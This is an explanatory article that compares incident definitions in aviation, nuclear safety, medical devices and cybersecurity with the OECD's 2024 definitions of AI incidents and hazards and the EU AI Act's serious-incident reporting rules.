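# The OECD's 2024 definitions of AI incidents and hazards, and what they took from aviation, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity

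## What "incident" meant in four older fields before AI

In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The OECD is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It works largely through statistics, policy research and shared standards, which governments may write into their own laws. Its work on AI incidents began with *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), which compared how existing standards and laws in other fields use "incident", "accident", "hazard" and related words. Many of its entries came from aviation, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity.

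Incident reporting means collecting accounts of what went wrong, or nearly did, so that others can avoid repeating it. The definition of "incident" determines what gets reported, because an operator with a duty to report incidents must first judge whether an event was one. If the word covers only events in which somebody got hurt, a near miss between two airliners goes unrecorded, along with the fault that caused it. A definition that covers anything that could conceivably go wrong produces so many reports that the useful ones are hard to find. The four fields defined the term differently, partly because they wanted the reports for different purposes.

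### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the worldwide rules on investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The corresponding European Union (EU) law is *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). In the preamble, the EU stated that particular account should be taken of Annex 13. The wording is much the same elsewhere. For example, the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft accident and incidents* has nearly identical definitions of an incident and a serious incident.

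For a crewed aircraft, an accident has to fall between the moment when the first person boards intending to fly and the moment when everyone has left. It takes one of three forms:

- a person dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with a part of it, or from jet blast;
- the aircraft suffers structural damage that would normally need major repair;
- the aircraft goes missing or nobody can reach it.

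A death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. An injury counts as serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within a week. The definition of an accident excludes small dents from hail or birds, damage confined to a single engine, and injuries that people inflict on themselves or one another.

An incident is any occurrence in the operation of an aircraft, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". A serious incident is one with "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". An annex to the European Union regulation lists typical cases, including a near collision in which a crew had to manoeuvre to avoid the other aircraft, and a flight that only narrowly avoided hitting the ground. *Definition of a serious incident*, published by the Swiss accident investigation body SUST, adds fuel shortage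 and the incapacitation of a crew member in flight.

A serious incident in aviation is therefore one that killed nobody, because a death would have made it an accident. People outside the field can easily misread the term, and the OECD later gave it nearly the opposite meaning.

Aviation investigators treat near-disasters much like disasters. An independent national authority must investigate every accident and serious incident, with an exception for some drones and light aircraft when nobody was killed or seriously injured. It may also investigate lesser incidents if it expects to learn from them. The sole aim is "the prevention of future accidents and incidents without apportioning blame or liability". Any "person involved" who knows of an accident or serious incident must report it. In the European Union, that includes the owner, the crew, the operator, people who designed, built or maintained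 the aircraft, air traffic services that handled it, and even staff of the aviation regulators.

A second law, Regulation 376/2014, extends reporting to a broader range of safety occurrences. The rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade, but the European Union reasoned that growing traffic and more complex technology could still increase the number of these accidents. The regulation keeps the 2010 definitions and defines a "reporter" as an individual person, not a company. It also provides for "disidentified" information, meaning reports without the personal details.

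### Nuclear safety

Nuclear safety rates events on a numbered scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's own Nuclear Energy Agency drew it up in 1990, after several accidents in the 1980s had attracted international media attention. They wanted a scale like those for earthquakes, to tell the public how bad an event was in terms that meant the same in every country. The IAEA's user's manual, *INES* (2009), lists seven levels in ascending order: anomaly, incident, serious incident, accident with local consequences, accident with wider consequences, serious accident and major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are together called "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 "accidents". Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and an event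 that kills one person by radiation Level 4.

Officials score an event in up to three areas and take the highest score as its rating. The first is the effect on people and the environment, measured by the radiation doses people received or, for large releases, by the amount of radioactive material that escaped. The second is the effect on barriers and controls inside a major facility, which includes a reactor core melting even if the containment holds everything in. The third is defence in depth, the use of several safety provisions so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm.

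The scale includes near misses through its defence-in-depth criterion. Most reported events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody, and rating them by consequences alone would put them all at zero. The scale's designers therefore let raters also score how far an event weakened the safety provisions. An event without actual consequences can reach Level 3 at most, and only where a complete failure of the safety provisions could have caused an accident of Level 5 or above.

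INES rates pure near misses no higher than Level 3, but events that cause actual harm can also be rated Level 3 or lower. In an endnote to the OECD's survey, Perset and colleagues mistakenly treat "anomaly", "incident" and "serious incident" on INES as terms for situations that could lead to harm, and reserve actual harm for the accident levels. According to the IAEA, Levels 2 and 3 also cover "lower levels of actual consequence to people or facilities". In one of the manual's worked examples, industrial radiographers' iridium source came loose and fell unnoticed onto a tower platform. Employees found the piece of metal the next evening and handled it, and one person suffered severe radiation burns to a hand. The event is rated Level 3, a serious incident. It would have been Level 4 if more than three people had suffered such burns, and Level 5 if more than thirty had.

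INES thus separates incidents from accidents by severity, not by whether harm occurred. Perset and colleagues quote the right definition in one of their tables, where the IAEA describes incidents as events "less severe than accidents". Their endnote better fits the survey's entry for the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. In its vocabulary, an incident that causes harm can be called an accident, and one that does not is a near miss. The error is small, but the endnote is attached to the sentence in which the survey separates potential from actual harm.

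INES applies only to civil safety, so raters leave out malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation. National officers in more than 60 countries report events voluntarily, and the IAEA encourages them to do so within 24 hours if an event reaches Level 2 or attracts international interest.

### Medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, defines an incident in Article 2(64) as "any malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device" on the market. The definition includes inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side-effects, and use errors that stem from the device's ergonomics. Nobody has to be harmed, so a misleading instruction leaflet is enough. Software with a medical purpose also counts as a device.

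Article 2(65) introduces harm in its definition of a serious incident, which is an incident that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" a death, a serious temporary or permanent deterioration in a person's health, or a serious public health threat. Such a threat is an event that could bring an imminent risk of death or serious illness and may need prompt action.

Suppose a software fault makes an infusion pump deliver ten times the set dose. Under the device rule, this is a serious incident if the patient dies, and also if a nurse stops the pump in time, because the fault might have led to a death. Aviation would use different words for the two cases. Putting them in one class makes sense if the main purpose is to find and correct a fault that may exist in thousands of other pumps.

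The manufacturer reports, and how fast depends on the gravity of the case:

- within 2 days of learning of a serious public health threat;
- within 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health;
- within 15 days for other serious incidents.

These are outer limits; a manufacturer must report immediately once it establishes that a causal link between device and event exists or is reasonably possible, and must report even if it is unsure whether a case qualifies. Known side-effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified are exempt from individual reports. For those side-effects, and for incidents that are not serious, the European Union requires "trend reporting", which means the manufacturer must tell the authorities about any statistically significant rise in frequency or severity that could upset the balance of benefit and risk. Few other reporting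 rules have anything like this requirement, which catches problems that look trivial in each single case.

The regulation does not require doctors, users or patients to report incidents, though governments must encourage them to. When one of them does report an incident, the authority passes the case to the manufacturer, which must either file a report or explain why the incident was not serious. The authority can reject the explanation.

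The 15-day limit may change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing 30 days for certain serious incidents, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. The European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Cybersecurity

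Cybersecurity events are often attacks, whereas the typical event in the other three fields is a failure. Perset and colleagues see this as a reason cybersecurity uses "incident", since "accident" would suggest that nobody meant the harm. INES excludes malicious acts, and in aviation an injury that one passenger inflicts on another does not count as an accident. A security team cannot exclude deliberate acts in this way, especially in the first hours, when it may not know whether it is dealing with an intruder or a broken server.

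Technical standards in cybersecurity differ on whether an event must have had an impact to count as an incident. ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard, defines an information security incident as one or more related events that "can harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations", so the possibility of harm is enough. The 2018 version of the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is narrower. It defines an incident as an event that the organisation has determined to have an impact on it and that calls for response and recovery.

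European law is closer to NIST on this point. The NIS2 Directive (European Union, 2022), which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of the services that depend on networks and information systems. It is the only law compared here that defines a "near miss", as an event that could have compromised these things but "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". Its most serious category is the large-scale incident, which exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states.

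The duty to report applies to "significant" incidents, a test that includes potential harm. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. If an attacker encrypts a hospital's patient records, there is an incident because the records are unavailable. It is significant even if staff manage on paper and no patient is harmed, because losing the records was capable of causing serious damage. If a mail filter had blocked the attacker's message, the hospital would have had a near miss, which it may report but need not.

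NIS2 therefore has two tests. The system must actually have been compromised, but the resulting damage need only be possible. A single contrast between "actual" and "potential" harm doesn't distinguish these tests, so people who borrow from cybersecurity have to decide whether they mean the compromise or the damage.

The deadlines are much shorter than for medical devices. Organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours that mentions any suspicion of a malicious act, then a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The deadlines are short because the national response team or authority that receives the reports can help contain the damage, and it is supposed to answer within a day where possible. According to *Incident reporting*, a leaflet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the reports also give a deeper understanding of the effects of incidents.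 Under EU rules, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

Companies may have to report the same breach under several laws, including the EU's data protection and financial resilience rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the Commission's proposal for a single entry point for all of these reports. NIS2's thresholds and deadlines would stay the same, according to the law firm Kennedys in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

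### The four vocabularies compared

The phrase "serious incident" means different things in different fields. An air accident investigator uses it only for events in which nobody died. On INES it can mean a burned hand, or failed safety systems with no injury, and to a device manufacturer it may well mean a death. The table uses the European rules for aviation, devices and cybersecurity, and INES for nuclear events.

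| Field | Word for realised harm | Word for a near miss | Is potential harm reportable? | Who reports | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Accident, if the harm is grave; otherwise incident | Incident, or serious incident if an accident was highly probable | Yes; notification of serious incidents is mandatory | Any person involved, from crew to manufacturer | Three named classes, no numbers |
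| Nuclear (INES) | Accident (Levels 4–7); lesser harm can be an incident (Levels 2–3) | Incident (Levels 1–3); no separate word | Yes, but voluntarily, in general from Level 2 | National officers | Seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the last |
| Medical devices | Serious incident, if the harm is grave | Serious incident, if the harm might have been grave | Yes, on the same terms as actual harm | Manufacturer; clinicians, users and patients may | Incident and serious incident, with a shorter deadline for graver cases |
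| Cybersecurity (NIS2) | Incident | Near miss | Yes, once a system has been compromised; near misses are voluntary | The affected organisation | Incident, significant incident, large-scale incident |

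## How the OECD arrived at its definitions, 2022 to May 2024

One of the OECD's expert groups began working on AI risk and incidents in 2020, well before the 2023 stocktaking appeared. In March 2022 the OECD discussed a global incident tracker with companies in Singapore, including Google, Microsoft, Grab and several banks. By May it had a list of open questions: what counts as an AI incident, who should report it and to whom, what would motivate them to do so, and whether reporting should be compulsory. The experts gave priority to the definition.

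### The working definition of 2022

Two informal workshops in July and August 2022 discussed a "strawman" definition, a draft meant to attract criticism. Participants came from the European Commission, NIST, the European standards body CEN-CENELEC and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mostly from the press, about harm involving AI. In November the OECD's staff presented the result to the Working Party on AI Governance, on which member governments sit. As Perset and colleagues record it, an AI incident was an event where the development or use of an AI system either

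- "caused harm to person(s), property, or the environment"; or
- "infringed upon human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination".

A second version put the word "allegedly" in square brackets and treated infringing human rights as one way of causing harm rather than an alternative to it. Participants had pointed out that the chain of causes behind an AI incident may be hard to prove, and they wanted guidelines that distinguish causing an incident from nearly causing or contributing to one. Most of the debate on rights was about evidence. Some participants suggested counting only infringements with legal precedent, while others thought any test based on rights would be a problem because tangible harm can be difficult to show.

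Workshop participants also agreed that a definition should cover events in which an AI system "nearly caused" harm, but place them in separate tiers below incidents. In a near miss, harm was avoided "as a matter of circumstance rather than safety measures". A hazard was a known deployment that carried a particular risk of causing incidents, or that people reasonably suspected had already caused some. Participants warned that mandatory reporting might discourage companies from reporting voluntarily, leaving near misses unrecorded.

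The editors of the AI Incident Database had reached a similar arrangement. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that didn't meet the database's criteria, including at least nine about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints where nobody had yet documented a misidentification. The paper proposes a lower tier of "issues" for alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The proposal follows aviation databases, which separate accidents from incidents, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system in computer security, which separates a known weakness from an event in which it exposes somebody's data. The paper credits the OECD discussions with shaping its definitions, and Paeth did initial research and drafting for the OECD.

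### From the stocktaking to the final paper

In January 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Incidents, with co-chairs from the European Commission, NIST, the White House and Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents* page, the group met online every four to five weeks. Its two tasks were to develop a common reporting framework and the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), both of which needed a definition of an AI incident.

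The OECD released its stocktaking, the research for that definition, on 27 October 2023. It covered more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Perset and colleagues wanted the definition to align with reporting in fields such as product safety, cybersecurity and aviation, and to leave each country room for its own legal framework. Their tables show how aviation law, INES, the Medical Device Regulation and several cybersecurity standards define "incident", "accident" and "serious incident".

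The OECD's final paper, *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), omits those tables and refers readers back to the 2023 stocktaking. It credits its wording to the 2022 concept note, the draft EU AI Act, discussions among the experts and governments, and the United Nations and Red Cross definitions of a disaster, but it doesn't credit any phrase to aviation, nuclear safety or medical devices. The evidence that the OECD borrowed from those fields therefore comes from the stocktaking and from similarities in the wording.

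The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the paper on 14 March 2024, and the OECD published it in May.

### The five definitions

An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which developing or using one or more AI systems, or a malfunction in them, "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm:

- (a) injury or other harm to the health of one or more people;
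- (b) disruption to the way critical infrastructure is run;
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of laws on fundamental rights, labour rights and intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI incident is serious under (a) if it leads to death or serious harm to health, and under (b) if it leads to a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. Under (c) and (d), the OECD only adds the word "serious". The most serious class is the AI disaster, a serious AI incident that disrupts the life of a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources.

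The other two terms cover potential harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster.

The 2024 definition of an AI incident is wider than the 2022 draft. It replaces "caused" with "directly or indirectly leads to", which eases the problem of proving a chain of causes. It also adds infrastructure, communities, labour rights and intellectual property. It drops "allegedly", although the AI Incident Database's definition still uses "alleged".

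The OECD added clarifications that widen the scope further. "Use" includes uses outside the system's intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not, so both a fraudster's deepfake and a faulty diagnosis count. Harm to health includes psychological harm. Hate speech and disinformation come under (c), while financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property under (d). Harm can also occur during development, before the system is broadly deployed. The OECD gives the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

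An incident may also arise when two or more AI systems interact, including "agentic" ones, which pursue a goal with some independence. For example, two trading agents might each work as designed and still cause a loss together. The older definitions mostly start from one aircraft, one device or one organisation's network, so this is one of the few clarifications written specifically for AI.

Small incidents can also add up to a serious one, which is why the definition includes a "series of events". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch case in which the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and an editor could record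 one incident or one for each family. Trend reporting deals with a similar problem for medical devices, but the OECD has no equivalent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to count repeated failures as an unsolved question.

### "Incident" instead of "accident"

The choice of "incident" follows cybersecurity most closely, because in both fields somebody may intend the harm. Perset and colleagues point out that attackers can poison an AI system's training data, and that people can use a perfectly working system for illegal ends, as when an employer secretly monitors staff with facial recognition. Draft AI laws and the civil society groups that documented AI harms also already used "incident". Some researchers had written of "AI accidents", but Paeth and colleagues note that this term is less popular and nominally excludes deliberate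 harm.

The OECD took the word "incident" from cybersecurity but applies it only when one of the four harms has happened, whereas under NIS2 a compromised system is enough.

On this point the OECD departed from most of what it had surveyed. In the 2023 stocktaking, Perset and colleagues wrote that in technical standards incidents usually "have the potential to cause harm" and "may or may not result in harm". In 2024 the OECD changed the emphasis considerably, citing the same survey for the statement that actual harm "is often associated with the concept of an incident".

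The change is greatest for serious incidents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines a serious incident as a near-accident, whereas a serious AI incident is one that caused grave harm. Perset and colleagues wrote, introducing their table of "serious incident" definitions, that the term is commonly associated with significant harm, including death. But the table contains three laws or draft laws, on aviation, medical devices and AI, that at the time all covered events that had harmed nobody.

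There is still a good argument for the OECD's choice. Most people would find it odd to call something an "AI incident" if nothing bad happened, and a single distinction between actual and potential harm is easier to explain than aviation's terms. But safety specialists from the older fields will misread the most important term unless somebody warns them.

### Near misses and hazards

The experts' first ranking went from hazard to near miss, incident and severe incident. They later folded near misses into hazards because, as Perset and colleagues explain, it was hard to determine objectively when a situation comes close to causing an incident. The 2024 paper has no separate term for a near miss. In a clarification, it classes all "events that could have led to an AI incident" as AI hazards.

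One clear benefit of the merger was that the final wording dropped the 2022 draft's distinction between harm prevented by luck and harm prevented by a safety measure. The draft counted an event as a near miss only if luck prevented the harm, which would have left out many instructive cases. In aviation, a near collision is a serious incident even if the crew avoided a collision with a well-executed manoeuvre, and NIS2 expressly includes events that were "successfully prevented".

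It did not remove the difficulty that prompted it, though, because someone still has to decide whether an event "could plausibly" have led to harm. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, welcomed the inclusion of near misses but objected that the definition of a serious AI hazard gives companies no clear procedure for deciding what to report. His example is an AI developer that learns its system will help amplify an attack on a water treatment plant's network. If no specialist in water infrastructure is on call, the response team may not know whether grave harm is plausible.

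Older regimes reduce such doubts by listing concrete events. Ortega points to the US nuclear regulator, which requires a report when certain emergency systems activate, and to US aviation rules, which name in-flight fires and crew members too ill to do their jobs. The European Union lists 16 typical examples of serious aviation incidents. Such a list is easier to write for aircraft, which fail in fairly well-known ways, than for all uses of AI. The OECD could still have written one for particular uses, and the experts' objection applies less to a list than to a general test of closeness.

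Paeth and colleagues say the word "hazard" comes from product safety, and they expected it to become the dominant term. The OECD changed the word's meaning. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety aspects in standards, a hazard is a "potential source of harm". The guide has separate terms for a "hazardous event", which can cause harm, and a "hazardous situation", in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A defective brake is a hazard in this sense, and its failure on a hill is a hazardous event. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance, which is closer to the guide's other two terms.

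Other fields use "hazard" more loosely than ISO. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an aviation hazard as "a situation or an object" with the potential to cause injury, damage or a loss of function. *Hazard*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, is closer to the OECD's definition and describes a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause harm. *AI Hazard Management* (2023), a proposal for managing the root causes of AI risks, keeps ISO's idea of a source but warns that definitions written for particular sectors don't immediately suit AI. For example, the road vehicle standard limits hazards to malfunctions, but an AI system can do harm while working as intended.

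The OECD did not use its own meaning of "hazard" consistently. One clarification says hazards include "elements of the design, training, and operating context" of a system, which are sources of harm, not events. That sentence comes almost unchanged from the stocktaking's discussion of the ISO concept. "Circumstance" is probably broad enough to cover both, but the ambiguity matters to anyone counting hazards, because a flawed set of training data can exist for years and contribute to thousands of separate events.

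### Disasters and degrees of severity

"Disaster" is the easiest borrowing to trace. UNDRR's *Disaster* defines it as a "serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society" that leads to losses. An accompanying note adds that the effect "may test or exceed" the community's capacity to cope. The OECD moved this remark into its definition, where it adds little because "may" does not clearly distinguish one event from another. The OECD also left out the UN's explanation that disasters arise when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. That idea would have suited AI, since the same faulty system does more damage where people depend on it and have no alternative.

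The OECD adopted no numbered scale like INES. In the stocktaking, Perset and colleagues wrote that severity terms nobody can quantify risk being "vague and subjective", but that numbers lead to "arbitrary choices in threshold selection". Numbers are also hard to compare between countries, since a loss of a million dollars means different things in different economies. The stocktaking included one scale made for AI, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That scale had five levels, from "negligible" to "critical", and rated near misses by the harm they had almost caused.

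The OECD called seriousness highly context-dependent and let each jurisdiction define it differently. This made it easier for many governments to agree. It is also hard to see what unit could measure a death, a power cut and a copyright infringement together, whereas INES can use radiation doses. But even an arbitrary threshold, such as aviation's 48 hours in hospital, is useful if everyone uses it, because investigators in two countries will usually classify the same injury in the same way. Two countries that apply the OECD's definition may disagree about whether a broken arm is "serious harm", and their totals of serious AI incidents would then not be comparable.

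### A self-driving car in OECD and aviation terms

In the stocktaking, Perset and colleagues illustrated the tiers with a self-driving car that is first on sale with a known defect, then fails to stop at a junction but hurts no one, and finally causes harm. The table applies the 2022 draft, the 2024 definitions and, by analogy, aviation law to each stage.

| Stage | OECD draft, 2022 | OECD, 2024 | Aviation equivalent |
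|---|---|---|---|
| The car is on sale with a known defect | Hazard | AI hazard, or serious AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to grave harm | Hazard |
| It runs a junction and nobody is hurt | Near miss | AI hazard or serious AI hazard, as before | Incident, or serious incident if a grave crash was highly probable |
| It injures someone | Serious incident | AI incident, or serious AI incident if the person dies or suffers serious harm | Accident if the injury is fatal or serious; otherwise incident |

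Under the 2024 definitions, the car's classification need not change when it runs the junction, because the defect could already plausibly have killed someone when the car was in the showroom. In aviation, the equivalent event might turn a known weakness into a serious incident, which an independent authority would normally have to investigate. The AI Incident Database also distinguishes the defect from the event. Paeth and colleagues cite its Incident 8, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, as a "near harm" event that counts as an incident.

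Grading hazards by severity doesn't restore the distinction. In 2023 Perset and colleagues suggested reserving "serious hazard" for cases with "a high probability" of leading to a serious AI incident, which is close to aviation's test for a serious incident. The final definition requires only that grave harm be plausible. Almost any driving fault in a self-driving car could plausibly kill someone, so a car that stops slightly late at an empty junction and one that misses a child by a few centimetres can both be serious AI hazards.

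## How the definitions met the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The OECD's definitions are not legally binding, but the EU AI Act uses very similar wording to define incidents that companies must report. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main safety duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring staff, scoring borrowers and identifying people by their faces, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident", and Article 73 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, to report any such incident to the authorities.

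### How near misses dropped out of Article 3(49)

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly "leads, might have led or might lead" to grave harm. The Medical Device Regulation, passed four years earlier, uses "led, might have led or might lead to". The similar wording suggests that the drafters probably took the phrase from device law, and other parts of the Act support this inference. Both laws set maximum reporting times of 2, 10 and 15 days. Both also require a company to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters its product "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

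The 2021 proposal listed death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It separately required providers to report any "malfunctioning" that breached laws protecting fundamental rights. The adopted text combines both in one definition, which probably explains why it begins with the odd pair "an incident or malfunctioning".

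During the negotiations, lawmakers removed potential harm from the Act's definition of a serious incident. The text that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 covers only an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The OECD reprinted this definition in an annex to its own paper.

If an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue and the patient dies, this is a serious incident under the AI Act. It isn't one if a dispatcher notices the mistake in time, even though the same fault may exist in every other call centre that uses the system. Medical device law would treat the two cases alike. Under the AI Act, providers don't need proof that their system caused the harm, only a reasonable likelihood that it did, but the harm must have happened.

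The narrower text spares providers and authorities many reports, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the reporting duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists as the first aim an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. For most high-risk systems, authorities will now receive that warning only after someone has suffered serious harm.

### Article 3(49) and the OECD's serious AI incident

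The two definitions have the same four-part structure, and parts of them match almost word for word.

| Element | Serious AI incident (OECD) | Serious incident (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | Incident or malfunctioning of an AI system |
| (a) Health | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or groups | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
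| (b) Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management or operation |
| (c) Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws on fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights |
| (d) Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

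The OECD's definition is wider in most respects. It covers harm to communities, which has no counterpart in the Act. It also covers harm that occurs while a company is still developing a system, whereas Article 73 concerns systems already on the market. The OECD's inclusion of labour and intellectual property rights makes less difference than it appears to in the table, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects fair working conditions and intellectual property.

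The Act covers more violations of rights than the OECD's definition, which requires a violation to be serious. Point (c) of Article 3(49) omits the word "serious". Read literally, it would require a provider to report a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected a single applicant.

### Borrowing in both directions

The similarity is deliberate. The OECD wrote that its definition of a serious AI incident "aligns with" the one proposed for the Act, and it thanked three European Commission officials for their feedback. It also said that it based its definition of an ordinary AI incident partly on the draft Act's definition of a serious incident. It apparently took the draft Act's list of grave harms and removed the words "serious" and "irreversible" to cover incidents of any size. The OECD's own 2022 draft already required actual harm, so that requirement did not simply come from the EU.

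The OECD also credits the draft Act for its definition of an AI hazard. This credit may refer only to the list of harms, which is the same for hazards and incidents. But the 2021 proposal also covered events that "might lead" to harm. European lawmakers deleted that wording, and the OECD may well have kept the idea in its definition of a hazard.

The Act never defines "incident", so the Commission's draft guidance refers to the Medical Device Regulation, NIS2 and the OECD, whose definitions of an AI incident and a serious AI incident it reproduces in full in a footnote. The OECD had itself built its definition of an AI incident from the Act's definition of a serious incident. When the Commission published the draft in September 2025, it announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that it was seeking alignment with the OECD's monitor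 and reporting framework.

The OECD's definition of "incident" doesn't work in Article 3(49) because it includes the harm, whereas the Article treats an incident as something that leads to harm. Using the OECD's meaning there would make a serious incident an event that leads to harm that leads to serious harm. The Commission cites the OECD but in practice uses the medical-device concept. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which closely resembles the device regulation's "malfunction or deterioration". Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, none of which has to hurt anyone.

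The Commission's phrase "unplanned deviation" arguably excludes harm from a system that works exactly as its developer planned, which the OECD's definition clearly includes. Yet one of the Commission's examples of a reportable case is a loan model that rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods because it was designed to use postcodes as an input. The final guidance would be clearer if it dropped the reference to deviation.

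### Who reports, and how fast

A provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know the exact place, it goes by the business address of the deployer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer. Deployers who identify a serious incident (AI Act) must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer.

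Providers must report at once, and at the latest:

- 2 days after becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a "widespread infringement", meaning an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries;
- 10 days after becoming aware of a death;
- 15 days after becoming aware of any other case.

EU medical device law uses the same reporting deadlines as the AI Act but applies them to slightly different categories. It gives a manufacturer 10 days, not 15, to report an unanticipated serious deterioration in a patient's health. Under the AI Act, a provider that can't finish its report in time should send an incomplete one first.

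The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The rule against altering the system matters more for software than for most devices, because a routine update can overwrite the evidence. The Commission lists software updates, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files among the changes the rule could cover. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days after notification and immediately inform the Commission of every case.

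The AI Act follows medical device law in having the company investigate its own product and report to a regulator that can order it off the market. Aviation uses independent investigators. Companies know their systems best, but they also have more reason than an independent investigator to conclude that a case falls just short of the definition, which leaves considerable room for judgment.

### How the Commission reads the four kinds of harm

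The European Commission considers an incident a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This includes indirect causes, such as an AI system misreading a scan and a doctor giving the wrong treatment because they relied on that reading. The Commission would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors and would limit the reporting duty to intended uses and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The OECD includes misuse of any kind.

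For serious harm to health, the Commission adapted a list from official medical device guidance. It includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, any condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay, and treatment needed to prevent such outcomes. Psychological illness counts if it keeps a person from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. The list partly fixes a weakness in the OECD's text, which lets each country decide what "serious" means. A broken arm temporarily impairs a body function, so authorities in Lisbon and Helsinki should both treat it as serious. The threshold is also lower than aviation's 48 hours in hospital.

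The Commission proposes treating property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Perset and colleagues had warned against this kind of arbitrary threshold in 2023, though it gives companies something they can check.

The test for infrastructure is much harder to meet because the disruption has to be irreversible. Examples include having to rebuild physical plant, losing essential records for good, and needing years to replace a rail junction or substation. A week-long nationwide blackout would not meet the test if engineers then restored the grid undamaged, although any deaths it caused would count under point (a). An attack that locked a hospital's records until staff recovered them from a backup would not meet it either. The 2021 proposal already used the word "irreversible",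 and the OECD copied it. None of the four older fields requires irreversible disruption. NIS2, for instance, treats severe operational disruption as significant whether or not it is permanent.

The Commission narrows the text on rights. It says providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", because the duty applies only to serious incidents. Otherwise, it argues, authorities would receive reports that call for no action. Its examples are a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit model that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

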